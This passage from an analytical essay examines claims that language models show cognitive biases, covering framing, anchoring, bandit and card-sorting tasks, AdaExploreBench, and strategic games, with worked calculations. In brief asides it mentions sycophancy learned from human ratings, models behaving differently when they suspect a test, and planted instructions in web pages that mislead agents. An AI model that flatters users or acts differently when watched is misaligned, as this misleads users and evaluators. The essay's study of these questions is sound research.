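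Code in a prompt is usually relevant, but it can still be wrong. A programmer who receives a colleague's draft along with a specification treats the draft as relevant and checks it. Here the code could be checked against the examples in the prompt, because the wrong lines would not produce the outputs shown. Suppose a programmer starts out 95% sure that code in a prompt is correct and 99% sure that the examples are. Once the two conflict, the chance that the code is the correct one is about 0.95 × 0.01/(0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 16%. So even a programmer who began with strong confidence in the code should conclude that it is probably wrong. A model that copies the wrong lines anyway is giving them too much weight by the standard of someone who wants working code.

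The presumption is also weaker for an agent that reads web pages and emails, because strangers often write them and some have a reason to mislead the agent. If following a helpful hint saves one minute and following a planted one wastes nine, the agent should follow unchecked hints only where fewer than one in ten are planted.

The same applies to the anchoring tests by Malberg and colleagues. In their example, a manager is asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" before choosing a budget. The number was randomly generated, but a real colleague who mentioned 87% would probably have a reason. A researcher could tell the model that the number is random. If the model's answer still moves towards 87%, a presumption that the number is relevant no longer explains the shift.

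### Charges that are harder to answer

Thorstad does not claim that every allegation fails. He accepted that there was good evidence of framing effects in language models, and that these effects were undesirable, in Thorstad (2024), *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper. He was referring to Talboy and Fuller (2023), *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, which used Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One version of the problem gives the number of people a programme would save, and the other gives the number who would die. The models' preferences changed with the wording, as people's do. The revised paper has no case study of framing and leaves it among the allegations that still need assessing.

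Framing effects are hard to excuse by appealing to the environment, because both versions of a question describe the same one. Malberg and colleagues tested for them by giving a percentage in one version and its complement in the other, and the models' average score was 0.41. If someone argues that the wording implies advice, as with the medical treatments discussed earlier, the same coin-toss test applies.

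Some framing items are weaker than others. Knipper and colleagues ask a model to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate, and count choosing the second as biased because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive. But a patient can survive an operation that fails. If none of the second surgeon's failures are fatal, a patient who mainly wants to live should choose that surgeon.

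In the same study, prompts that included words such as "objective" and "accurate" also usually reduced bias. The average share of unbiased answers on availability rose from 0.72 with the barest prompt to 0.87 with one that described the qualities of a good answer. A request for accuracy adds no information about how safe flying is, so a model that answers correctly only after such a request didn't lack information about the environment. A defender of the model would have to argue that it had reason to think the user wanted something other than an accurate answer.

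Inconsistency is a separate problem. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found that a single model's answers to the same task varied significantly. Many errors also did not resemble human biases, and some were mistakes in arithmetic or violations of the rules of logic and probability. The arithmetic mistakes would still be mistakes if the odds were different or there were a hidden rival.

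Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that the user or developer controls. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 0 it takes the most probable word, while at 1 it picks each word as often as its probability indicates. Suppose a one-word question has two possible answers, and the model gives them accurate probabilities of 70% and 30%. As with the two buttons, it is right 70% of the time if it maximises (temperature 0) and 58% if it matches (temperature 1). The model's estimate is as good as it can be, so the lower accuracy at 1 is due to whoever chose that temperature. Varied answers can be useful when a user wants ideas, or when an opponent is trying to predict the next move, but not in a test with one correct answer.

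### Where the biases come from

The usual explanation is that models pick up human habits from the human writing they learn from. Later training can add to these habits. Huang and colleagues cite work by Itay Itzhak and others which found that teaching models to follow instructions amplifies certain biases. They also cite research that traces sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to training based on people's ratings of answers.

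Thorstad considers another suggestion by Dasgupta and colleagues. If people and language models give the same odd answer despite being built very differently, the answer may be a good one that both reached independently, because such different agents would be unlikely to make the same mistake. This argument would be persuasive if the models had not learned from human writing. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of showing a pattern found in people if the pattern is rational. If the pattern is a mistake, a model that learned independently might have a 10% chance of showing it, so finding it in that model would multiply the odds that it is rational by eight. A model trained on millions of pages by people who make the mistake might have a 60% chance of repeating it, so finding the pattern there would raise the odds by only a third.

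Copying also weakens the defence that a rule suits the environment that formed it. If selection gave starlings their preference for informative prey, it did so because the preference got them more food. But in the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, whether or not the decisions described in the text turned out well. If investors often write that a falling share is bound to recover, a model that predicts this sentence does well in training even if the shares never recover. The fact that this training produced a habit therefore shows at most that the habit helped the model predict what people write.

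A defender could still argue that the model may have inherited a useful habit from people, who have it because it works for them. This argument requires evidence that the habit does work for people and that the model is making decisions in similar conditions. For example, giving extra weight to recent events may help a person whose world changes from month to month, but that justification doesn't apply to a model estimating a fixed probability from a complete set of records.

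Ratings, by contrast, reward a model for the effect its answers have on raters. If raters prefer agreement, agreeing with them is a successful strategy in that environment, but it doesn't suit a user who wants to know whether a business plan has a flaw.

Human writing also contains a great deal of advice about biases, so a model that copies it may not behave as people do. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which is known as the disposition effect. The models tested by Malberg and colleagues strongly preferred to do the opposite. They may have absorbed the standard warning against holding on to losing shares, though the experiment can't establish this. It is also unclear whether the preference is a mistake. Selling the share that has fallen makes sense if prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, and selling the one that has risen makes sense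 if they tend to reverse. The choice is arbitrary only if past price changes don't help predict future ones and taxes and fees don't matter.

Removing biases can run into the same difficulty as measuring them. To find patterns of activity inside models that correspond to biased judgment, Huang and colleagues compared prompts stating that earlier examples are often reliable guides to future performance with prompts stating that they are not, and labelled the second kind "debias". But whether earlier examples are a reliable guide depends on the environment. Adjusting the models' internal activity reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% across the four groups of biases studied. For judgment biases, it also lowered one model's results on general tests of ability by up to 19 percentage points. The adjustment may have removed an error, or it may have made the models less likely to learn from examples.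 Testing them on tasks where past cases do predict the next one would help to tell which.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may believe that the test itself is part of its environment. Zhou and colleagues' prompts begin with "Please act like a participant in this survey." A model that takes this literally has reason to answer as a typical person would, mistakes included, so a low rationality score could mean that it followed the instruction well. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that models may have seen similar questionnaires in training and be recalling the answers instead of working them out.

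A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also change what it is reasonable to infer from a prompt. Suppose a model would sensibly move its estimate 40% of the way towards a number that a colleague mentions, because colleagues usually have a reason for mentioning one, but would ignore a number that it knew an experimenter had chosen at random. If it is 90% sure that it is in an experiment, it should move only about 4% of the way. It would then show almost no anchoring in the test and much more at work, and both responses could be sensible. But if numbers mentioned at work are sometimes arbitrary too, the test would have missed a real weakness.

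The same suspicion undermines Thorstad's defence of the models that copied faulty code. Codex and CodeGen may have had no reason to expect a trick, but a model that recognises a well-known programming problem paired with a broken solution does have one, and can no longer presume that the code is there to help.

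## Language model agents in changing environments

A model that answers a single written question gets no feedback on its choice. Researchers can learn more by having a model choose repeatedly and showing it the results, because they can see whether it learns and change the odds along the way. A benchmark that assumes a fixed environment can unfairly penalize an agent for continuing to explore a changing one, but this does not justify committing to one option too soon.

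### Two machines that stay the same and four that drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit problems that psychologists had already given to people. In the simpler problem, the agent chose ten times between two slot machines with fixed average payouts. In the harder one, it chose 300 times among four machines whose average payouts started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. Each average then took a small random step every round while drifting back towards 50. Some models answered at once, while others reasoned in writing first, either because the researchers invited them to in the prompt or because their developers had trained them to.

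All the agents did well with two machines. The 45 people who had played lost an average of 11 points per game compared with always choosing the better machine, and the models lost between 11 and 20. The differences were much larger with four drifting machines. The table shows total regret after 300 rounds.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | 2,473 |
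| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 |

The 31 people who played this version had an average regret of 1,509, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, had 1,532. Each model played only 15 times, so the small differences among the best agents mean little. Nobody could have reached zero, because regret was measured against the highest payout any machine gave in each round, which depended partly on luck.

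The UCB rule, designed for fixed worlds, had a regret of 2,308. It gives all of a machine's past payouts equal weight. Under the formula for drift, a player who stays with one of these machines should give its newest payout a little over half the weight. Both UCB and the models chose the machine with the best record most consistently around round 50, and less consistently afterwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they committed too early, as if the payouts were fixed, and adjusted only after a lot of contrary evidence.

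The models had little reason to expect drift from the prompt. Its description of the machines, which "provide uncertain rewards over time", also fits machines with fixed averages, so it was reasonable for the models to assume fixed averages at first. Keeping that assumption was unreasonable, because a player who stayed with the machine that begins at 80 would see its payouts decline. That machine falls to about 63 on average by round 50, while individual payouts vary by only a few points around the current average.

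One of the measures in this study also depends on the assumed environment. Zhang and colleagues fitted a choice model to each agent's decisions and estimated how strongly the agent favours options it is uncertain about. The estimate was positive for people (0.88) and negative for every language model, but it was also strongly negative for UCB (−9.98), a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty. The fitted model assumes drift, so uncertainty about a machine grows with every round it isn't played. UCB's bonus depends mainly on how often the agent has tried the machine, however long ago. A negative estimate may therefore mean only that an agent doesn't treat old knowledge as out of date. With the two fixed machines, UCB's estimate was positive (1.40).

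The study also contains a clear case of too much exploration. When Zhang and colleagues extended the two-machine game to 300 rounds, the random exploration of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not decline. That is a mistake in a fixed environment. It is also hard to defend as a guard against change, because when these two models had to answer at once, they had the highest regrets of all with the drifting machines. Random exploration is a poor way to keep up with change because it is as likely to pick a machine the agent has just tried as one it last tried fifty rounds earlier.

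### Committing to one option

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 that they were space explorers looking for gold on planet X or planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials under each combination of odds and settings.

In one version, both planets had gold on 25% of visits. In 90% to 97% of games at the lowest temperature, the models made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet. Wang and colleagues say that an unbiased learner should divide its visits about evenly, as people did on average in an earlier experiment. But a player can expect to find gold 25 times no matter how it divides its visits, so the goal of finding gold doesn't require an even split.

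How the models reached their choice is easier to criticise. They almost always started with X, and after finding nothing they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. Suppose a player starts out thinking every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each planet. If it has found gold on 5 of its first 20 visits to X and has never tried Y, it should estimate a success rate of 6/22, or 27%, for X and 50% for Y. Staying with X is then a mistake even if the success rates never change, and it did no harm in this experiment only because Y was no better.

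In the other version, X had gold on 75% of visits and Y on 25%. At the lowest temperature, the models chose X on 95% to 98% of trials and found gold about 73 or 74 times, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing X. Wang and colleagues still fault them for rarely checking Y again. A player who knows the odds and knows they are fixed loses half a find on average with each visit to Y, so this criticism makes sense only if the odds might change, which they never did in this version. Elsewhere, researchers have made the reverse criticism, faulting cautious agents for checking in a world the researchers assumed was fixed.

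The good scores are weak evidence of good learning, however, because the models tended to start with X, which was the better planet. The experiment would be more informative if Y were the better planet in half of the games.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found that language models committed early to one option in a task where doing so can reduce accuracy. In a game of 50 arithmetic problems, a model passed each one to one of two other agents, A or B, after seeing how often it had used each agent and how well each had done. A answered correctly 60% of the time and B 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games. In most games they gave nearly all the problems to one agent, often B. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm usually ended up favouring A while still trying B.

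Settling on the worse agent isn't always a sign of bad judgment when the two are this close. If a model gave 25 problems to each, A would have the better record only about 72% of the time, and using B throughout would lose only five correct answers on average. The evidence against Qwen is much stronger, because it often gave nearly all the problems to A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, which loses about 20 correct answers out of 50. After five failures in a row by A, a player who initially considered all success rates equally likely should estimate A's at 1/7, or 14%, and B's at 50%.

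A further test with Qwen helps to explain the failure. When one agent had a success rate of 60% and the other 40%, Qwen chose the worse agent for most of the last ten problems in half of its games, as often as if it had picked an agent at random at the start and kept it. This fell to 23% of games when Choi and colleagues put the UCB formula in the prompt, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to read them. The formula and the calculator prescribe the same policy for the same environment, so the difference between them comes from Qwen's failure to calculate reliably, not from its beliefs about the environment.

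### When the sorting rule changes

Models do better when the feedback is clear and they know a change is coming. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a card-sorting task that psychologists designed to test mental flexibility. In each of 64 rounds, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which one counts. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without notice. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got more matches right than the 120 human participants, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the humans.

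Judging by their errors, the models seemed less flexible than people. People made more random errors than perseverative ones, which come from continuing to apply the old rule after it has changed. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than random ones. A person who makes many perseverative errors on a clinical test may seem rigid.

An ideal player would also show the models' pattern. Suppose that colour, shape and number always point to different cards. When the rule changes without notice, the ideal player applies the old rule once more and gets it wrong. It then has to guess between the other two rules and is wrong half the time. Each change therefore leads to one perseverative error and an average of half an error of another kind, a ratio of two to one. Over 64 rounds, this player would meet about six changes and make about six perseverative errors, though it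 could avoid some of them by noticing that every change follows eight correct answers. A second or third perseverative error after the same change would count as rigidity, so researchers should count those separately.

Adapting was easier in this task than with the drifting slot machines, partly because the prompt included a warning that the rule changed periodically. The feedback was also clearer, since a single "incorrect" proves that the rule the model is using is wrong, whereas a single low payout may be bad luck. The models' success therefore shows that they can drop a rule when the evidence is plain and they have been told to expect a change. It is weaker evidence that they would look for a change on their own.

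### AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In one of its 256 scenarios, a factory supervisor must decide how to handle a work order. The options, from weakest to strongest, are to leave the schedule alone, reorder the jobs on the line, authorise overtime, or move the work elsewhere. The agent sees eight numbers describing the situation. A hidden rule based on three of them determines the reward for each action, and the other five are irrelevant.

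The agent makes 96 decisions, in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 test cases and see the exact payoff of all four actions in each. Testing doesn't reduce its score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the payoff rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant numbers stops mattering and a different number matters instead, while the effect of a second one is reversed. The prompt says that the rule may or may not change, but not when, and suggests testing again if results get worse. The agent's history keeps only the payoffs of past decisions, not their details, so the agent has to rely mostly on its own tests.

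The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices that are nearly as good as the best one. Choosing at random scores 0 on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100. The researchers also ran an otherwise identical version in which the rule never changed.

| Model | Score with a change | Score without | Tests per scenario with a change | Tests without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
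| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | not run | 88 | not run |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 99 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 113 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 5 | 5 |

Removing the change raised scores by an average of 6.2 points across the six models in the main comparison, and by 5.3 points across all seven models that played both versions.

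#### Why the matched pair matters

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores higher than GPT-6 Sol when the hidden rules stay fixed, but lower when they change. Its weakness is in adapting, which neither column shows by itself. Scores from a changing world depend on both learning a rule and noticing when it no longer holds, so on their own they would make DeepSeek look worse at working out rules. An agent that never checks its rule again loses nothing in a fixed world, so scores from that setting can't reveal this failure.

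The pair also helps show which way an agent errs. An agent that assumes a fixed world should do well without a change and much worse with one. An agent that forgets too quickly or explores too much should do poorly in both versions, with a smaller gap between them. The two kinds of learner in the earlier example of estimating a drifting quantity differed in this way. But an agent that learns hardly anything, as seems to be true of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, should also show a small gap, so the gap is informative only alongside the scores.

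GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same in both versions, but it ran about 75% more tests when the rule changed. It evidently responded to its environment, and the extra testing may have made up for much of the damage. Even so, scores for all six of the stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol, fell immediately after the change, by 27 points on average, and by the end each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. Since GPT-6 Sol scored about the same without this setback, something must have held it back in that version too, perhaps that it tested less.

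#### Free checks that nobody makes

In AdaExploreBench, unlike in a bandit problem, checking whether the rule has changed doesn't lower an agent's score, and the results aren't random. An agent could repeat a few old tests before each batch, and any difference in the payoffs would prove that the rule had changed. The usual reason to check only rarely therefore doesn't apply, and the agents had already read in the prompt that the rule could change.

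Most models hardly used this opportunity. After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated an average of fewer than one of its old tests per scenario, compared with 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When asked to describe the rule before the change and again at the end, GPT-6 Luna gave the same description in 66% of scenarios, and Gemini did so in 12%.

Requiring a minimum number of tests before every batch left the average score about the same, and GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 8 points. Leaving past decisions visible raised the average by 10 points, so the models were better at using evidence than at finding it. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 4 points lower when it could see past decisions. It cut its own tests from 42 to 17 and almost stopped repeating old ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that evidence from before the change misled it.

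A model can also have the right evidence and still not revise its view. In the factory scenario, the best action depended partly on the speed of the production line. Falling output called for stronger action at first, but rising output did after the change. GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in whether output was rising or falling. Overtime scored higher when output was rising, and leaving the schedule alone scored lower, which showed that the effect had reversed. In the next batch, the model still moved a job elsewhere, apparently because output was falling steeply. That scored −0.33, while reordering the jobs would have scored 0.5. At the end, it correctly identified which number had replaced another, but still described the effect of output as it had been before the change.

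In most factories, falling output is a reason to step in, and a model that has read a lot about factories has good grounds to believe so. Human judges also found these reversals less plausible than the replacements, rating them 4.1 out of 5 against 4.6. Across all models, the final descriptions captured 34% of the replacements but only 11% of the reversals, and background knowledge may well explain part of that difference. That knowledge doesn't excuse the agent's choice, since the agent had been told that a hidden rule set the payoffs and had just seen the rule's new effect. But if it contributed to the error, a model might miss a more natural change in a real factory less often.

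### Good news, bad news and a near-optimal comparison

A perfect score is a demanding benchmark, because even an excellent learner needs time to discover a new rule. It is fairer to compare an agent with the best possible learner in the same environment. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a different alleged bias.

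Researchers had language models play choice games adapted from psychology and learn from the results shown in their prompts. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. This pattern reversed when a model learned the outcome of an option it had not chosen, and disappeared when the model did not control the choice. People show similar patterns, which psychologists often describe as optimism or as a tendency to confirm one's own choices.

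To see what such an asymmetry does, suppose an agent keeps an estimate V of how often an option pays. After a win, it moves V towards 1 by a fraction a of the distance, and after a loss, it moves V towards 0 by a fraction b. If the option pays with probability p, upward and downward moves balance on average when a × p × (1 − V) = b × (1 − p) × V, or

V/(1 − V) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p).

If a equals b, the estimate settles around p. If a is three times b, the agent estimates 87.5% for an option that gives a reward 70% of the time, and about 56% for one that gives a reward 30% of the time. Both estimates are too high, so the agent fails a test of accuracy. But it still ranks the better option higher, so if it seeks rewards and has enough experience with both options, it will usually choose correctly.

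When rewards are rare, the asymmetry can even help an agent whose choices are somewhat random, but it hurts when rewards are common. If two options give a reward 20% and 10% of the time, the agent estimates 43% and 25%, so the difference grows from 10 points to 18 and the better option stands out more. If they give a reward 90% and 80% of the time, the difference shrinks to about 4 points.

Schubert and colleagues trained artificial agents on the same sort of task with meta-reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network plays many games, and training adjusts it to earn more until it is close to the best possible learner for those games. The trained agents' choices showed similar asymmetries. This undermines the inference from asymmetry to bias, because an agent trained only to earn reward can show the same pattern.

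To test a language model agent for a suspected bias, researchers can choose a task, a goal and a range of environments, train a second agent to do nearly as well as possible across that range, and analyze both agents' choices in the same way. If only the language model shows the suspected pattern, and it also earns less than the trained agent, the charge of bias has good support. If both show the pattern, it isn't evidence of a fault on its own, because it may be a good policy or a product of the analysis. For example, an agent that sensibly stays with a good option after one loss can look as if it ignored the loss.

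Two agents can share an asymmetry while one has far more of it, so the comparison should cover its size as well as its direction. The trained agent is also near-optimal only for the environments it was trained in. If the odds in those games were always fixed, matching that agent would not show what is sensible when the odds change. Optimism is riskier in changing environments because it delays the response to an option that has gone bad. Suppose an option that used to pay 70% of the time stops paying altogether, and another is known to pay 50% of the time. A learner with a = b = 0.2 starts from an estimate of 0.7 and falls below 0.5 after two losses. A learner with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 starts from 0.875 and takes six losses to fall below 0.5.

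Later results make it unlikely that language models show an optimistic asymmetry in every task. In a gambling task with fixed odds, Li and colleagues estimated that four of their five language models gave losses more weight than people did, and that GPT-4o gave them about as much. In the card-sorting task, the same kind of analysis suggested that DeepSeek-R1 reacted less than people to being right and more to being wrong. These estimates aren't directly comparable with those of Schubert and colleagues, because the weight an agent gives a loss is different from how fast it learns from that loss.

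Nobody has yet published this comparison for AdaExploreBench, so it is unclear how much of the 5.3-point gap a near-optimal learner would also show. Researchers could use the benchmark's 1,000 additional training scenarios to find out.

### Which way the errors run

Most of the failures in these experiments are failures to explore or to check again, whereas a benchmark that assumes a fixed world would unfairly penalise agents for exploring and rechecking. The table sorts the main failures by how they look in each kind of world.

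| Behaviour | In a fixed world | In a changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Giving nearly all problems to an agent that is right 10% of the time | Mistake | Mistake |
| Staying with a poor planet without trying the other | Mistake | Mistake, and usually a worse one |
| Staying with a planet known to pay 75% and almost never checking the other | Close to the best policy | Mistake if changes are likely enough |
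| Random exploration that never declines | Mistake | Possibly useful, but the two models that did this fared badly |
| One perseverative error after each unannounced change of rule | Does not arise | Unavoidable unless the player can predict the change |
| Ignoring free checks after learning that the rule may change | Harmless if the rule is fully known | Mistake |

An agent that settles on an option before it has good evidence is irrational whether or not its environment changes. The mistake is worse in a changing environment, because the agent will also miss any improvement in the options it ignores. If the environment might change, an agent could have good reason to return to a worse option more often than a stable environment would warrant, but not to leave the better option untried.

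Whether a well-informed agent is judged irrational for no longer checking does depend on whether the environment is assumed to be fixed. The trade-off theorem implies that a policy that loses almost nothing in a fixed world must do badly in some changing one. The near-perfect scores on planet X are therefore a reason to run the same models, with the same prompt, in a version where the planets swap odds halfway through. The models would then have to detect that X's odds had worsened, and an agent that normally chooses the same planet again after 98% of unrewarded choices might take a long time to detect this.

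## Language model agents among competitors

In those experiments, the rewards from the planets and slot machines did not depend on what anyone else did. Agents that buy, sell or bid for their users have rivals, and a researcher can misjudge these agents in two opposite ways. The researcher can ignore the rivals, as when a benchmark for a lone duck is applied to ten ducks sharing a pond. Or the researcher can assume that the rivals are perfectly rational and score the agent by its distance from Nash equilibrium.

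Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and every unit earns a profit of 15 minus the two firms' total output. A firm that makes x units while its rival makes y earns x(15 − x − y), which is highest at x = (15 − y)/2. A researcher who leaves out the rival sets y to 0 and concludes that the firm should make 7.5 units. If both firms make 7.5, they earn nothing. In equilibrium each output is the best response to the other, so x = (15 − x)/2 and both firms make 5. But 5 is the best output only if the rival also makes 5. If the rival makes 9 regardless, the best response is 3 units, which earns 9, while the equilibrium output earns 5. A fairer test of an agent is how much it earns against the opponents it actually has, or those it has reason to expect.

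### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In one well-known game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists call such games beauty contests, after a competition in which, as HSE University explains, the real task is to predict which faces most people will find attractive. Since the average can't exceed 100, the target can't exceed about 67. If everyone therefore guesses no higher than that, the target can't exceed about 44. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, every guess falls to 0, which is the equilibrium.

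Real groups stop well short of that. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, students' guesses averaged 36.73. If the others average 36 and the group is large, the best response is about 24. In a small group, the player's own guess also affects the average. With n players, of whom the others average m, a guess x hits the target exactly when

x = (2/3) × [(n − 1)m + x]/n, or x = 2(n − 1)m/(3n − 2).

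For 18 players and Nagel's average, x is 24.0. A guess of 0 would miss the target by 23 and lose to anyone who guessed between 1 and 46.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, described 16 earlier experiments of this kind to five language models and collected 50 guesses from each model for each experiment. The table shows average guesses for four of the games, all with 18 players. The "best guess" column applies the formula (adjusted for the target fraction) to the original human players' average guesses.

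| Target and opponents | Human average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, students | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds, students | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds, first-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
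| Two-thirds, game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Llama is closest to equilibrium in all four games but furthest from the best guess in three of them. Claude is closest to the best guess in three. A lower guess is better only until it reaches the target. Dolan (2026), in the news story *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, described the models as often outperforming humans in games like this, but the researchers told Dolan that their results showed differences between models and people, not superiority.

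Every model correctly guessed lower against the conference audience than against the first-year students. This is better evidence of strategic skill than closeness to 0, because it shows that the guesses depended on the opponents. The prompt may also have lowered the guesses. It described each model as equal to its opponents in skills, knowledge and intelligence, which is some reason for the model to expect them to reason as far as it does.

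The two standards often agree for weaker players. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of five sizes in the two-thirds game with students. The smallest model's guesses averaged 53. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 17.7, the closest of the five to both 0 and 24. They call the larger models "smarter" for approaching equilibrium, but by that measure Llama 4 Maverick, at 2.8, would be smarter still, even though 2.8 is farther from 24 than 17.7 is.

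*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite result, that models reason less deeply than people do. The models took at most one step of the argument, which gives a guess of about 33, though they moved towards equilibrium when the game was repeated. A guess of 33 is poor against Nagel's students but nearly perfect in a large group whose guesses average 50.

People can misjudge models too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that participants guessed lower, and chose 0 more often, when they knew that their two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. Both models actually guessed 50. If the closest guess wins, the mistake was harmless, because a guess of 0 makes the average 33.3 and the target (two-thirds of the average) 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

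With only two players, departing from equilibrium is a mistake. If they guess a and b, the target is (a + b)/3, which is always below the midpoint, (a + b)/2, so the lower guess always wins. A player who picks 0 therefore can't lose. Yet the models averaged between 18.7 and 26.0 against a first-year student, and none of them identified 0 as the safe choice when explaining their guesses. GPT-4o mini, for instance, explained a guess of 22 by assuming that others would guess around 50 and then taking two-thirds twice. Most people also miss that 0 is safe. In the original study, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose it.

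### Two predictable opponents

Equilibrium play can also be too cautious. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six language models play rock-paper-scissors for points. A win with rock gave the winner 4 points and the loser 0, any other win gave 3 and 1, and a tie gave each player 2. The equilibrium strategy is to choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. It earns an average of 2 points per round against any opponent, so it only breaks even against one whose next move is obvious.

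In their matches, both people and models tended to choose the three moves about equally often. Against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, always playing rock earns (2 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.33 points per round. The best response to such an opponent is therefore far from the equilibrium mix.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the models against two bots that each followed a simple rule 80% of the time. Bot A's rule was to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats its last move. Bot B's rule was to repeat its move after a loss and, after a win, switch to the move that its last move beats. The table shows average leads after 50 rounds, including an equilibrium player's expected lead of zero.

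| Player | Lead over Bot A | Lead over Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| People | +6.30 | +24.72 |
| Language models | +14.56 | −15.56 |
| Equilibrium player | 0 | 0 |

One habit can account for the models' results against both bots. After a loss, many models usually switched to the move that their previous move would have beaten. For example, a model might play scissors, lose to rock and switch to paper. Bot A probably repeats rock, so the model wins. Bot B probably switches to scissors, so the model loses again and is likely to repeat the error.

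The right policy against Bot B is to repeat a winning move and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats one's own last move. A player who knew this would win about 30 more rounds than it lost. People won about 6 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about 6 more than they won. The models kept using a losing rule against an opponent with a fixed habit, and even equilibrium play would have done better. Claude 3.7 was an exception and finished 13 points ahead of Bot B, while DeepSeek-R1 finished 53 behind. Each model played each bot only three times, so the rankings are less certain than the overall pattern.

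### When cooperation pays

Zheng and colleagues' other game was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 65 points, and if both defect, each gets 35. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

Repetition changes this, because a player can punish a defector later. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Continued cooperation is worth 65/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting at once is worth 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is about 0.54 (35/65) or higher. A player who expects this kind of opponent should therefore cooperate when δ is 0.75 but not when it is 0.5. People cooperated in 27% of rounds at 0.5 and 38% at 0.75, while the models cooperated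 in about 38% at both.

That average covers very different policies. At δ = 0.75, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 98.7% of rounds and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.8%. Constant defection is the best response to an opponent that cooperates regardless, but it does badly against one that would have returned cooperation. Claude's near-constant cooperation is harder to defend, since two of the six models in the pool almost never cooperated and Claude gave up 25 points each time it cooperated with a defector.

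The clearest mistake is that Claude 3.5 cooperated at different rates under two descriptions of the same one-round game. It cooperated 37.5% of the time when the prompt gave the number of rounds as one, and every time when the prompt gave a zero chance of continuing after the first round. Defecting earns more in both cases, so no belief about the rival can justify the difference for an agent trying to earn points.

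### Restraint between two firms

Two firms can both earn more by producing less than the equilibrium amount. In the duopoly, each firm earns 5 × (15 − 10) = 25 in equilibrium. If each makes 3.75 units instead, each earns 3.75 × 7.5 ≈ 28.1. A score based on distance from equilibrium would count this improvement as an error.

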